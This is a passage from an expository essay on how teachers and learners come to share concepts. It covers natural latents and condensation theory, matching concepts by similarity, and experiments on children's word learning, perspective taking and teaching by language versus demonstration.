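| Kind of object | Yes | Yes |
| Scratch on the teacher's side | No | No |
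| Kind, plus scratch on the teacher's side | Yes | No |
| "There is an object here" | No | Yes |

The proof uses the fact that two independent things can't always match unless neither varies. Once L is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so whatever the teacher works out from X₁ is independent of whatever the learner works out from X₂. But by redundancy, both work out the same T. If T has a certain value with probability p given L, the probability that both arrive at that value is p × p, because they are independent, and also p, because they always match. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. T therefore cannot vary once L is fixed, so L determines T.

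Redundancy is also necessary, because the learner may use any variable that satisfies mediation. One such variable is X₂, the full appearance of the learner's own side, since someone who already knows everything about X₂ can learn nothing more about it from X₁. A learner who uses X₂ predicts both sides as well as the teacher does, but has no variable for the scratch on the far side. For this learner to have T, T must be recoverable from X₂ alone. The learner could equally have used X₁, so T must also be recoverable from X₁ alone. Together, these two requirements are redundancy.

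If T and L are both natural latents, each determines the other, and they differ only in their labels, like "teapot" and the German *Teekanne*.

This guarantee is weaker than it may look. First, redundancy and mediation pick out everything that the two sides have in common as a single bundle. Suppose each pot has one glaze all the way round, either blue or white. The natural latent is then the kind together with the colour, because even among teapots, the glaze on one side predicts the glaze on the other. Two people can share this bundle and still disagree over whether "dax" names the kind or the colour, which is the original problem with the mug. Second, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who want to communicate should use words for natural latents, but acknowledge that they would still have to find out which word goes with which natural latent, over which parts of the world.

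The other weakness is that the learner may be able to compute the kind of object without having a concept of it. Someone whose variable fully describes one side of a teapot could work out from it that the object is a teapot, but may never have done so. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect minds to often represent natural latents explicitly. A natural latent contains the least information that accounts for all the dependence between the parts, so it suits a mind that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel. It also contains the most information that every part carries, so it suits a mind that may be missing some of its inputs.

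Gases are more uniform than objects such as teapots, and the temperature of a gas is probably the best case for the view that different minds can be expected to have the same concepts. Measuring any small region of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same temperature, and regions that are far enough apart have almost nothing else in common. *The Plan*, a research update from 2025, adds that after a short time the energy, the number of particles and the volume summarise everything that can help anyone predict the motion of the gas. This is a fact about the gas, so it is equally true for a human observer and an alien one.

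### When one side can mislead

Some kettles look like teapots from certain angles, so real objects satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error as entropy, which is uncertainty in bits. If each side leaves at most r bits of uncertainty about T, and L falls short of perfect mediation by at most m bits, then

uncertainty about T, given L ≤ m + 2r

They work this out for a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which came up more often in the first. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so m is 0 and, by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

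The guarantee weakens quickly as the observations become less reliable. Suppose each side of the object suggests the wrong kind 1% of the time, and the learner's variable L satisfies mediation exactly. Each side leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the kind, and L leaves at most 0.16 bits out of an original 1 bit. If each side misleads 10% of the time, the limit rises to 0.94 bits, which is nearly all of the original uncertainty. The learner's concept may still match the teacher's closely, but the theorem no longer gives much reason to expect it.

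Often there is no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two observations are independent given something that can be fully determined from either one. Suppose old pots tend to be worn on both sides, so that the two sides match in three cases out of four. Every combination of worn and unworn sides occurs, so only something that is the same for every pot could be determined with certainty from either side. Such a constant can't explain why the sides usually match, so there is no exact natural latent. The teacher may put the pattern down to age and the learner to rough handling, and neither can use the theorem to translate the other's concept into their own.

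Grouping observations can help. One roll of a loaded die is little evidence of how it is loaded, but the first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of its bias. Similarly, someone who examined hundreds of spots on each side of a pot might estimate its overall wear closely enough to have an approximate natural latent, but a learner who sees the pot briefly from one side cannot.

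### Sorting information by what it is about

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with many latent variables at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares it to organising the notebooks at an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions from a known list. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is for the clerk to fetch as little text as possible. The questions correspond to what Eisenstat calls the given variables, and the notebooks to latent variables.

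Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary condensation*. A coin toss chooses a topic, animals or tools, and three words are then drawn from it. Each word is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic is one bit of information, and each word adds one more. The table shows how many bits the clerk has to fetch under three filing systems.

| Filing system | Any one word | Words 1 and 2 | All three words |
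|---|---|---|---|
| Each word complete in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic in a notebook tagged for all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic in a notebook tagged only for words 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The second system is the best possible, because the clerk never fetches more than the answers contain. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. The first system stores the topic three times. The third stores it twice, since the notebook for the first word must include the topic to be complete. These duplicates make the clerk fetch more only because visitors can ask several questions at once.

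In his talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, given on 2 September 2026, Eisenstat presented an approximate uniqueness theorem. In his models, each latent variable contributes to a different set of observed variables. Under certain conditions on how information is distributed, two such models of the same observations are approximately isomorphic, meaning that their latent variables can be paired so that each nearly determines its partner.

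*Research directions in condensation* (2026) sets out one set of conditions that should lead to a result of this kind. There must not be too many latent variables, the observations must be nearly independent given the right latent variables, and each latent variable must be recoverable from any large enough sample of the observations it contributes to. Matching the two models' variables one to one also requires that no two variables in the same model contribute to nearly the same observations. Without this condition, a small group of variables in one model still determines each variable in the other.

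Condensation can separate concepts that a natural latent would combine. In the glazed pots example, a third observation could be how the object feels to someone handling it in the dark. The kind of object affects both views and the feel, but the colour affects only the views, so an efficient filing system puts the kind in one notebook and the colour in another. It also has a notebook for a scratch that only one observation shows, which natural latents leave out. A natural latent could isolate the kind too, but only if someone thought to compare a view with the feel instead of comparing the two views.

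Even a perfect condensation doesn't always fix each concept separately. Kirchner notes that the agreement is cumulative, meaning that two good filing systems agree on the information in a notebook combined with everything in the more widely tagged notebooks. Suppose the colours are equally common and independent of the kind. Instead of colour, a learner could use a variable that records whether the object is "a blue teapot or a white kettle". This variable scores just as well as colour, because it also takes up exactly one bit and someone who knows the kind can work out the colour from it.

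A clerk might keep two notebooks that each mix colour with shape. An observation that shows colour without shape, such as a chip of glaze, would rule out this arrangement, because the clerk would need both notebooks to answer a question about the chip, when one notebook about colour would do. The variety of evidence matters more here than the amount. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng et al. (2025) prove a related result for machine learning, that enough diversity across classes makes it possible to identify the concepts behind the data. When there is too little diversity for some concepts, they can still give guarantees for others.

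Some situations have no good condensation. Suppose a stair light has a switch at each end and is on when the switches are in different positions. Any two of the three facts (the position of each switch and whether the light is on) determine the third, but one alone gives no information about either of the others. If there is a notebook for each switch, the clerk must fetch both, two bits in all, to answer a one-bit question about the light. With a third notebook for the light, the clerk could answer that question with one bit, but a visitor who asked all three questions would get three bits when two are enough.

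*Research directions in condensation* raises a similar doubt about ordinary scenes. A model might have one latent variable for the overall shape of a tree and others for its branches. The theory works well if each branch is tiny relative to the tree, because a sample that misses a branch still shows the tree's overall shape. But when a branch makes up a large part of the tree, its variable is hard to separate from the one for the overall shape. Demski adds that condensation counts only the effort of fetching the notebooks, not of computing an answer, and finds the rule for fetching them somewhat artificial.

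So far there is little evidence about how the theory applies to real minds or machines. Kirchner used it to score features extracted from small language models. One extraction method was a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. On artificial data with seven known concepts, the autoencoder came 86% of the way to the best possible score. It did worse than a simpler method when the shared information was which of 50 words had come first, because it split a single choice into many yes-or-no features. These results show that the score can be used to distinguish better from worse ways of dividing up information. Kirchner did not test whether two systems that score well will contain the same concepts, which is the claim that matters most for teacher and learner.

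### Matching concepts by their relations

Natural latents and condensation both require two minds to have some observations in common. In 2002 the psychologists Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky proposed a way to match two people's concepts without shared observations, using only how similar each person's concepts are to one another.

Suppose a teacher rates similarities out of ten and gives cup and mug 9, cup and bowl 5, and mug and bowl 3. A learner has three concepts, X, Y and Z, and rates X and Z at 9, X and Y at 5, and Y and Z at 3. These ratings are enough to match the concepts without anyone pointing at anything. Cup and mug must be X and Z in some order, since only that pair has a 9, so bowl is Y. Cup is rated 5 with bowl, and X is rated 5 with Y, so X is cup and Z is mug.

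There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten concepts in one mind with ten in another, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows. Goldstone and Rogosky used a network with a unit for each possible pairing, such as "cup goes with X". Two units strengthen each other if the two concepts in one mind are about as similar as their partners in the other, and weaken each other if they give one concept two partners. After many rounds, the network usually settles on a consistent set of pairings.

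The method fails when the similarities are symmetrical. If cup and mug were both rated 4 for similarity to bowl, swapping them would leave every rating unchanged, just as swapping "dax" and "wug" leaves every score unchanged in Lewis's game. Pointing once at a mug would show which was which. Goldstone and Rogosky also found in simulations that relations inside each system and links to the outside world work better together than either does alone. Pointing therefore has less to do than in Augustine's account. It doesn't have to establish every concept separately, since one successful naming can help fix the place of many others.

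The method assumes that the pattern of similarities is the same in both minds. A learner who cannot see colour may find a blue mug and a white mug identical, and so rate everything else differently. Two patterns can also match by accident, especially when there are few concepts.

### Whether the agreement can be taken for granted

The two theorems start from variables that teacher and learner share, but people first have to predict their own experience. The teacher and the learner sit in different chairs, and each predicts what they will see from their own. "The appearance of the handle side" is already an impersonal description, because it doesn't depend on where anyone is sitting. One objection is that people may describe the world impersonally largely because they need to communicate. If so, the agreement that the theorems assume comes partly from shared language and can't fully explain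 how people are able to share a language.

The objection is serious, but communication is probably not the only reason for impersonal descriptions. Someone living alone who walks round a teapot also has to keep track of which side is which. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, suggests that the two minds initially need to agree only that a few variables exist, such as the readings of scientific instruments. They may still disagree about many questions. This makes the assumption less demanding but doesn't explain how the first shared variables arise.

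Natural latents also require the two minds to assign the same probabilities to what they observe. The approximate theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in this agreement. Suppose a learner has seen only blue teapots and white kettles, while the teacher has seen all four combinations. Kind and colour are a single variable for the learner and two variables for the teacher. Both have sound concepts for what they have seen, but they assign different probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply. A child learning from an adult is ordinarily in this position.

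Another objection is that the meanings of many words may depend on how human brains learn. The mug is "behind" the box only from a certain viewpoint, and something is "salient" only to someone whose attention it can draw. Calling water "contaminated" usually implies that somebody would prefer it clean, and "too much" implies a standard of what is proper. People who say they are "feeling down" rely on the listener to understand an analogy with space.

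Some of these words are harder to learn than others. Any creature with eyes at a particular place could learn "behind", whatever its brain was like. Learning "salient" requires some form of attention but probably little that is specifically human. "Contaminated" and "too much" are harder, since a listener with different preferences would have to model what people care about to use them correctly. Such a listener might manage this by learning about people, but a theorem about the two sides of a teapot would help little. Analogies seem harder still, because a listener would need to find the same comparisons natural.

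Even for plain descriptions of objects, the programme has no settled account of most kinds of words. Nouns are the most promising case. Teapots share many properties, and someone who studied a few teapots closely could estimate most of those properties, so the category may be an approximate natural latent across teapots. For verbs, one suggestion starts with a rigid object such as a falling teacup. An observer can recover its shape from any moment of the fall, and its path from the movement of any one part. A noun would then name a group of similar shapes, and a verb such as "fall" a group of similar paths. But this leaves open which features make two shapes or paths similar, and it doesn't cover verbs such as "promise" or "forget".

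Adjectives raise a different difficulty. Any patch of a blue teapot is enough to identify its colour, so the colour may well be natural across the teapot's parts, and the same goes for a blue mug. But the two colours are separate variables, so we still need to explain why one word applies to both. One proposal is to mix many objects together and look for a variable that remains natural whatever the mixture. Another is to look for something that the relevant features of all blue things share. It's unclear which is right, or whether colour should be worked out before or after the kind of object.

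If the proposal about nouns is roughly correct, nouns should be easier to share between different minds than adjectives. Teapots and kettles differ in shape, weight, material and use, so a learner would have to miss many differences to confuse them, and several senses would reveal some of these. "Blue" depends mostly on sight, which a blind learner lacks.

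## Experiments in which teacher and learner see different things

The learner behind the cereal box took "dax" to mean blue because the teacher could see a mug that the learner couldn't. Psychologists have used buckets, screens and computer displays to create many such differences and see how people cope with them. In most of the experiments with children, a child hears an invented word and later has to pick one toy from several. A correct choice shows that the child has found the referent, but it doesn't show what the child takes the word to mean.

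### Naming a toy the child isn't looking at

A child who looks at one toy while an adult names another misses the named toy only through inattention, which is the easiest kind of partial perception to fix. In *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, Baldwin (1993) tested 48 infants aged 14 to 19 months. The experimenter sometimes looked at and named the toy that the infant was already looking at, and sometimes a different one. Afterwards, half the infants heard questions such as "Where's the peri?" The other half heard "Where's the one you like?", to check that infants weren't simply choosing a favourite.

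Infants of 14 and 15 months did not reliably learn the word even when it named the toy they were looking at. When the experimenter named a different toy, only infants of 18 and 19 months found the right one. Only half the infants answered the question about the word, leaving about eight in each age group, so the exact age of the change is uncertain. But the oldest infants clearly did not just assume that a new word names whatever they are looking at.

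In another experiment from 1993, Baldwin also took the toy out of sight during the naming. Samuelson, Kucker and Spencer describe the procedure, used with children of about 20 months, in *Moving Word Learning to a Novel Space*. The child played with two unfamiliar toys, one on the left of a table and the other on the right. Out of the child's view, the experimenter put each toy in a bucket and set the buckets down on the same two sides. The experimenter looked into one bucket and said "Modi!", but took out the toy from the other bucket first and let the child examine it before taking out the toy that had been named. The experimenter then offered both toys in the middle of the table and asked for the modi.

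The children chose the toy from the named bucket 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The first toy they saw after hearing the word was the wrong one, so a child who attached new words to whatever appeared next would have scored below 50%. Still, 67% is modest, since children would get the same score if they knew the answer about a third of the time and guessed otherwise.

Michael Tomasello and his colleagues had an adult search for a hidden toy. In one version, the adult said "Let's find the toma", picked up and rejected several unfamiliar toys, and was pleased with the last one. Children took "toma" to mean the toy that ended the search. In another version, the search failed because the toy was locked in a toy barn. *Two-Year-Olds Use Pragmatic Cues*, a 1995 paper by Tomasello and Nameera Akhtar, describes a search in which children did not see the named toy after hearing the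 word until they had to pick it out from the other toys in the game. Two-year-olds still chose correctly, and Tomasello's group later got the same result with 18-month-olds.

Cross-situational learning, in which a learner tallies what is in view when a word occurs, cannot explain this result. The toy in the barn was out of view, so such a learner would count the rejected toys instead. The children had to remember which toy was in which hiding place, work out that the adult wanted that one, and attach the word to their memory of it. Luchkina and Waxman (2021) use the term "verbal reference" for the ability to link a word to something through a mental representation of it. They conclude from their review that this ability emerges around the first birthday and becomes steadily more robust during the second year.

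In these searches, adult and child both know what is in the barn, so the toy is in their common ground although neither can see it. In experiments from 2002, the speaker was wrong about what was in a container and used a new word for its contents. Children as young as three, who knew what was really inside, attached the word to the toy that the speaker believed was there.

### What is new to the adult

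Akhtar, Carpenter and Tomasello (1996), in *The role of discourse novelty in early word learning*, tested whether two-year-olds keep track of what an adult has and hasn't seen before. In their first study, 24-month-olds and two adults played with three nameless toys. The toys then went into a clear box with a fourth that nobody had played with. The adults looked excited and said "There's a modi! Look, there's a modi!", which could have referred to any of the four. Compared with a control group, the children learned the word as a name for the fourth toy.

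That result might only mean that children attach new words to whatever is new to them. So in the second study the children played with the fourth toy too, but while the adults were away, so that it was new only to the adults. The children again took it to be the modi. Akhtar and her colleagues concluded that children of this age know that people talk about what is new, and that they judge what is new from the speaker's point of view.

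Samuelson and Smith (1998), in *Memory and attention make smart word learning*, offered a simpler explanation. People notice and remember things that don't fit their surroundings. For example, "donkey" stands out more in a list of foods than in a list of animals. In the second study, the child had never seen the fourth toy with these adults, so it stood out when they came back. The child was therefore attending to it on hearing the word, and didn't need to think about what the adults knew.

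To test this, Samuelson and Smith repeated the procedure with 48 children aged 18 to 28 months, but made the toy stand out by changing where in the room the child met it, rather than through what the adults had seen. The children again learned the word for the toy that was new to its setting. In *Grounding Development in Cognitive Processes*, Samuelson and Smith (2000) add that the child's success is still not an accident, because children and adults have the same sort of memory and attention, so what draws the attention of one will usually draw the attention of the other. They think children may learn about other people's intentions partly because they have so often attended to the right thing for simpler reasons.

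Attention leads the child to the right toy only when the same things stand out to both child and adult, as with the shared biases that Yurovsky describes.

Diesendruck, Markson and colleagues, including Akhtar, replied in *Two-year-olds' sensitivity to speakers' intent* (2004). They reasoned that if any conspicuous change of setting is enough, it shouldn't matter why the change happened. They tested 72 two-year-olds, who learned the word when someone had changed the toy's setting on purpose but not when the change was an accident. The children also failed to learn the word for the conspicuous toy when the speaker didn't know what had happened earlier.

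A defender of the attentional account could say that an accident draws attention to the accident, not the toy, and that a new speaker is another change of setting. But these replies make the account much less simple, because its defender must now specify in advance which changes draw attention to what. For two-year-olds, the reply by Diesendruck and colleagues seems stronger.

### Where the child was looking

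For younger children, the attentional account is stronger. In *Grounding Word Learning in Space*, Samuelson, Smith and colleagues (2011) returned to Baldwin's bucket task with children of 16 to 18 months. They suspected that the children had associated each toy with one side of the table. If so, when the experimenter looked into the left-hand bucket, the child looked left too, remembered the toy that had always been on the left, and connected it with the word.

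If so, the children should fail when the toys have changed sides beforehand, even though the experimenter looks into the bucket and says the name in the same way. The next table shows the results of this and several further experiments. Each row covers 12 to 16 children, and guessing would give 50%.

| What came before the naming | How the experimenter named the toy | Right toy chosen |
|---|---|---|
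| Each toy always on its own side | Looked into its bucket | 73% |
| Toys changed sides | Looked into its bucket | 48% |
| Each toy always on its own side | Pointed at the empty place where it had been | 72% |
| Each toy always on its own side | Snapped fingers on its side, with no toy in view | 67% |
| Each toy always on its own side | Pointed at the toy itself, now on the other toy's side | 41% |
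| No earlier play with the toys | Pointed at the toy itself | 79% |

The children's failure after the toys changed sides is weaker evidence against the idea that they understand intentions than it seems. A child may understand that "modi" means whatever is in that bucket, but still need to remember where the toys belong to know which toy is inside. The child could have found out when the toys came out of the buckets, but would have had to remember the word until then. Children may also have understood that someone pointing at an empty place meant the toy that had been there.

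The fifth row is harder to explain in this way. The experimenter pointed at a toy in plain view and named it, the clearest form of ostension, yet the children did no better than chance. The only difference from the last row was that the children remembered a different toy in that spot.

The cue had to be spatial. In one test, the two toys always appeared in the middle of the table, one on a red tray and one on a blue tray. When the experimenter later named one by pointing at its empty tray, the children performed at chance. Samuelson and colleagues report in their later review that children could put the toys back on the right trays 70% of the time. So they remembered which colour went with which toy, but didn't use it to connect the word with the toy.

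In *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects*, Morse, Benitez and colleagues (2015) found that the children's own posture matters as well. They tested 64 toddlers of about 16 months, in four groups of 16. In their version of the bucket task, the experimenter tapped the right bucket and said "modi" three times while looking the child in the eye. Toddlers who stayed in one position chose the right toy 71% of the time. When toddlers sat on a parent's lap to see the toys but stood up for the naming, or the other way round, the figure fell to 41%, not reliably different from chance. Standing up changes how the child's body is placed when turning left or right, though not what the experimenter means. Morse and colleagues argue that toddlers connect words and objects through these body positions. They had predicted the effect from a robot that worked in this way.

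Children under a year and a half therefore probably often work out what an adult is referring to by looking where the adult directs them and remembering what belongs there. By two, they also consider why an adult would say something. This account is a reasonable guess that fits the results, but none of these studies followed the same children from one age to the other, and the tasks differed as well as the ages. An experiment in which the adult looks at one toy but means another would separate the two explanations more clearly.

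### Speakers who cannot see everything

A barrier can hide an object from a speaker but not from a child, so the speaker can want something that only the child sees. In a 2006 study by Henrike Moll and Tomasello, an adult asked two-year-olds for help finding an object. Both could see one object, but another was visible only to the child. The children fetched the one the adult couldn't see. They understood that people don't search for what they can already see. However, the adult had looked back and forth between the visible object and the hiding place, which gave the children some help.

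Nurmsoo and Bloom (2008), in *Preschoolers' Perspective Taking in Word Learning*, removed this help and made the gaze misleading. They tested 32 children averaging 31 months old and 32 averaging 49 months. A cardboard screen with two compartments stood between the child and the speaker. The child could see into both compartments, but the speaker could see into only one, through a window. The children first looked at the screen from both sides, so they knew what the speaker could see.

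The child, the speaker and an assistant played with two unfamiliar toys. While the speaker was out of the room or had turned away, the assistant put one toy in each compartment. The speaker then looked at the toy in the window, said either "There's the spoodle!" or "Where's the spoodle?", and then held out a hand and asked for the spoodle. The spoodle must be the toy in the window if the speaker said "there", but the other toy if the speaker said "where", because someone would hardly ask where a toy was while looking straight at it.

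Nurmsoo and Bloom saw that a child could pass the "where" trials just by assuming that "where" questions are about hidden things. In a second experiment, with 18 younger and 18 older children, both toys were hidden from the speaker behind a screen. The speaker had put one there, and the assistant had hidden the other while the speaker was away. The speaker came back, acted surprised and asked "Where is the fendle?" The speaker knew where the first toy was but not the second. The table gives average scores out of 2. Guessing between the two toys would give 1.

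| What the speaker said | Correct toy | About 2½ years | About 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There's the spoodle!" | Toy in the window | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| "Where's the spoodle?" | Toy hidden from the speaker | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| "Where is the fendle?" | Toy moved in the speaker's absence | 1.61 | 1.72 |

The four-year-olds passed all three tests. The younger children were at chance when the speaker looked at the wrong toy. They still did better than if they had followed the gaze, which would have given them a score near 0, and they chose the visible toy less often after "where" than after "there". They did well in the second experiment, where no gaze pointed to the wrong answer.

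The second experiment has a possible flaw, because the right toy was also the one that had moved most recently. Nurmsoo and Bloom checked this with a trial where the assistant hid both toys, one after the other, while the speaker was away. Many children then handed over both toys, which was sensible because the question had no clear answer. Of the 23 who chose just one, 12 chose the toy hidden second, so the order alone did not determine their choice. Samuelson and Smith could still say that a toy that moves while the speaker is out, when the other doesn't, stands out on the speaker's return. But that wouldn't explain the first experiment, where both toys moved in the speaker's absence. A sceptic would therefore have to propose a different shortcut for each experiment, and it is simpler to suppose that four-year-olds consider what the speaker can see and knows.

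Children also consider whether a speaker knows the word. Three- and four-year-olds didn't learn "blicket" from someone who said "I don't know what a blicket is. Maybe it's this one." In another study, four-year-olds preferred to learn new names from a speaker who had named familiar objects correctly.

### Adults and the director task

Given these results, adults do surprisingly badly in the director task, which the psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues devised. *Combined eye tracking and electroencephalography during referential selection in dyadic interaction*, a recent study that used a simplified face-to-face version, describes the task. Two people sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves. One of them, the director, tells the other, the matcher, which objects to move. Some compartments have a back, so the director cannot see what is in them. Suppose there are two candles, one of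 them hidden from the director. When the director says "Move the candle", the director can only mean the one they both see, so the matcher has to rule out the other.

Nicholas Epley, Carey Morewedge and Keysar found in 2004 that six-year-olds and even adults often responded as if the director could see what only they could see. On their account, children and adults both start from their own view, but adults are better at correcting it. However, Aparna Nadig and Julie Sedivy had reported evidence in 2002 that the speaker's view constrains how children interpret a phrase while they are still listening to it, and not only as a later correction.

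Nurmsoo and Bloom suggest two reasons why preschoolers can succeed at their task when adults often fail at Keysar's: the children have only two toys to consider instead of a whole array, and the word is new. An adult who hears "candle" has to suppress a strong existing link between the word and the hidden candle, whereas a child who hears "spoodle" has no such link to either toy. The director task may therefore exaggerate how much an egocentric bias would interfere with learning a new word.

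*Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind* (2025) notes criticisms that the task may test selective attention, the ability to ignore a distracting object, rather than the use of common ground. The researchers replaced the barrier with a difference in vocabulary. Participants had to name an object on a bookshelf for imagined listeners of different ages and cultural backgrounds, choosing words that each listener would know. The researchers argue that in ordinary conversation people differ more often in which words they know than in what they can see. That seems right for adults, but between a parent and a small child both differences are common.

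*Understanding perspective-taking in multiparty conversations* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments in more moderate terms. Common ground makes listeners faster and more accurate, but they sometimes consider things that only they can see, particularly when someone asks them a question. This is often right, because a person who asks where the spoodle is lacks information that the listener may have, so the answer is likely to lie outside their common ground. A listener who considered only what both could see would give the speaker the toy in the window.

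The egocentric bias may also be partly a habit. According to *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* (2025), practice in judging visual displays from other people's positions can eliminate the bias in manual responses. The study didn't use a director task, and it is unclear whether such practice would help people consider what others know or want.

In all these barrier experiments, the listener sees more than the speaker and can solve the problem by ignoring what the speaker can't see. The listener already has all the information needed to do this. In the mug scene, the learner sees less than the teacher and has nothing to ignore. The teacher, who sees more, resembles Keysar's matchers.

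### A game for a teacher and a learner

In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) compared language and demonstration as ways for adults to teach a general rule instead of the name of one object. The learner had eight seconds to move a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points each. Every round had 20 objects in four clusters, and the learner had time to visit only one cluster. The learner saw the objects' shapes and colours but not their values.

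Circles earned points, triangles earned none, and squares lost points. Colour determined how many points a circle earned or a square lost, so a pink circle might earn 8 to 10 points and a turquoise circle only a few. For half the players, yellow and pink were swapped.

The teacher watched the learner play and could see what every object was worth. Some teachers also saw the learner's display beside their own, so they knew which shapes and colours went with which values. The others saw only the values. After each round, teachers either typed messages of any length or played the same round again while the learner watched. The learner saw the teacher's score in these demonstrations, but it didn't count, so teachers could collect bad objects to teach the learner about them. 164 pairs completed ten rounds, and another 111 people played alone.

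| Teaching | What the teacher (or lone player) saw | Number | Mean total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Values, shapes and colours | 42 pairs | 100 |
| Language | Values only | 39 pairs | 59 |
| Demonstration | Values, shapes and colours | 36 pairs | 98 |
| Demonstration | Values only | 47 pairs | 105 |
| None | Shapes and colours only | 55 players | 59 |
| None | Values only | 56 players | 168 |

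When teachers who used language could not see the shapes and colours, their learners scored 41 points lower, which brought them down to the score of people with no teacher. Learners whose teachers demonstrated instead scored 7 points higher on average when the teacher could not see the shapes and colours. The difference between the two effects, 48 points, has a standard error of about 14, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Learners' ratings of how helpful their teachers were showed the same pattern.

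Even the best-taught learners scored far below the 168 points of players who could see the values. This is partly because the totals include the first round, which learners played before any teaching, and the other early rounds, when they had been taught little.

Teachers who saw the learner's display mostly stated general rules, such as "pink is high positive, turquoise circle is low positive". Excluding common words such as "the", 24% of the words they wrote were for shapes and colours, compared with 2% for the other teachers. The other teachers referred instead to places and the order of events, as in "top left corner is the best" or "first one was -7". Words for place and order made up nearly a fifth of what they wrote, and these teachers also used more than twice as many numbers as the first group.

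Knowing which corner was best in one round was of little use in the next, because the objects changed. A message about the value of one object could have been more useful. If the first object had been a yellow square, a learner who remembered it could have concluded that yellow squares are worth about −7. This is ostension in writing, where the teacher singles out an object by its place in the game and the learner recalls what it looked like. Teachers could write as much as they liked, so in principle they could have conveyed the entire rule this way, one object at a time. But that would have taken many messages, and the learner would have had to remember the appearance of each object.

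Demonstration does this with no extra effort. A teacher who sees only values goes to the most valuable cluster and picks up everything positive. The learner sees these objects as circles, but the teacher doesn't need to know that. Nearly all the demonstrators just played as well as they could, whether or not they saw the learner's display, so it isn't surprising that their learners did about equally well either way.

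This robustness had a drawback, because watching somebody collect a pink circle doesn't reveal whether they wanted it for its colour, its shape or both. A teacher might collect three circles, two worth 8 and one worth 2, and score 18. The learner would see the total but not each circle's value.

To find out what each learner believed, Sumers and colleagues fitted a model to their choices in the last three rounds. It assumes that the appeal of an object is a sum of weights, for example

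appeal of a pink circle = weight of "pink" + weight of "circle" + weight of "pink circle"

and that the more appealing an object is, the more likely the learner is to collect it. There are 19 weights, for four colours, three shapes and their 12 combinations, and the model keeps most of them close to zero unless the choices suggest otherwise. A learner who collects circles of every colour gets a high weight for "circle", while one who prefers pink circles to all others gets a high weight for the combination.

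Learners who watched demonstrations gave more weight to "circle" than those who read messages, though still less than they should have. Only learners whose teachers wrote to them and could see their display gave "pink circle" about the right weight. Demonstrations conveyed more of the rule, but less precisely, while messages conveyed its most profitable part. Teachers who could use language well often mentioned the most valuable circles right away, but said that triangles were worthless only much later or not at all.

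The demonstrators could probably have taught better by collecting a single pink circle to show that it was worth 9, and then a single turquoise one to show that it was worth 2. Models of pedagogical inference assume that teachers do this kind of thing, but the researchers found no clear sign that anyone did. Teachers who saw only values would have had more trouble planning such a lesson, but those who saw both displays had the information they needed. They may not have had the idea, or may have thought the task was to play well. Sumers and colleagues suggest demonstrating first and then correcting in words, but no pair in their experiment could use both methods.

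### If the learner had been the one with less to see

In this game, the restriction was on the teacher. Demonstration worked so well because the learner could see everything the rule was about. If the learner's screen had shown all the objects in grey, the learner could still have discovered, by watching the teacher, that circles are good and squares are bad. But circles worth 9 and 2 would have looked the same, and the teacher's preference for one cluster of circles over another would have seemed arbitrary. As with the indigo and navy cloth, more examples would not have helped.

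Language would also have had trouble, because "pink circles are best" is useless to a learner who sees only grey. The teacher could say "go to the top left", which would earn points in that round, and could explain that the circles differ in a way the learner's screen doesn't show. A demonstration can hardly convey that difference, so language might be the better method for such a learner. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody in it played with a restricted learner's display.

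The reason language failed does carry over. To put a rule into words that a learner can use, a teacher has to know which features the learner perceives, whichever of them sees less. Everyone in the game had practised with both displays, so teachers who saw only values knew that the learner was looking at shapes and colours, and adapted by referring to places. But a teacher who wrongly believed that the learner saw pink would have kept writing about pink circles until the learner's choices revealed the mistake.

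## Recordings of parents naming things for children

In the experiments with buckets and barriers, researchers chose the toys, the word and the moment of naming. At home, a parent may say "mug" while filling one, looking for one, or talking about one that broke last week. Researchers have recorded families to find out how often a child has a fair chance of working out what a word refers to, and have studied the recordings in two ways.

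Researchers strap a small camera to the child's forehead to record roughly what the child has in view, which can differ a good deal from what an adult across the table sees. They also use the human simulation paradigm, which Jane Gillette and her colleagues introduced in 1999 and which Caplan and colleagues applied to clips from infants' cameras. Adults watch silent clips of parents talking to small children and guess the word the parent said when a beep sounds. Like a child who knows no words yet, they can't use the rest of the sentence as a clue.

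### One toy at a time

Yu and Smith (2012), in *Embodied attention and word learning by toddlers*, put cameras on six toddlers of about 18 months and on their parents. Each pair sat at a small white table in a white room and played with nine unfamiliar toys, three at a time. The researchers gave the parents made-up names for the toys and asked them to use the names while playing naturally. They did not tell the parents that they would test the children afterwards.

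Although there were always three toys on the table, the toddlers often had only one in clear view. Yu and Smith counted a toy as dominant if it filled at least 3% of the camera image and took up more room than the other toys combined. By this measure, one toy dominated more than 60% of the toddlers' images but only 12% of the parents'. When they raised the threshold to 5% of the image, the figures fell to almost 40% for toddlers and 5% for parents. The toddlers often created these views themselves by holding a toy close to their face, where it blocked out the others. With the 5% threshold, the dominant toy was in the child's hands 52% of the time and in the parent's hands 20% of the time.

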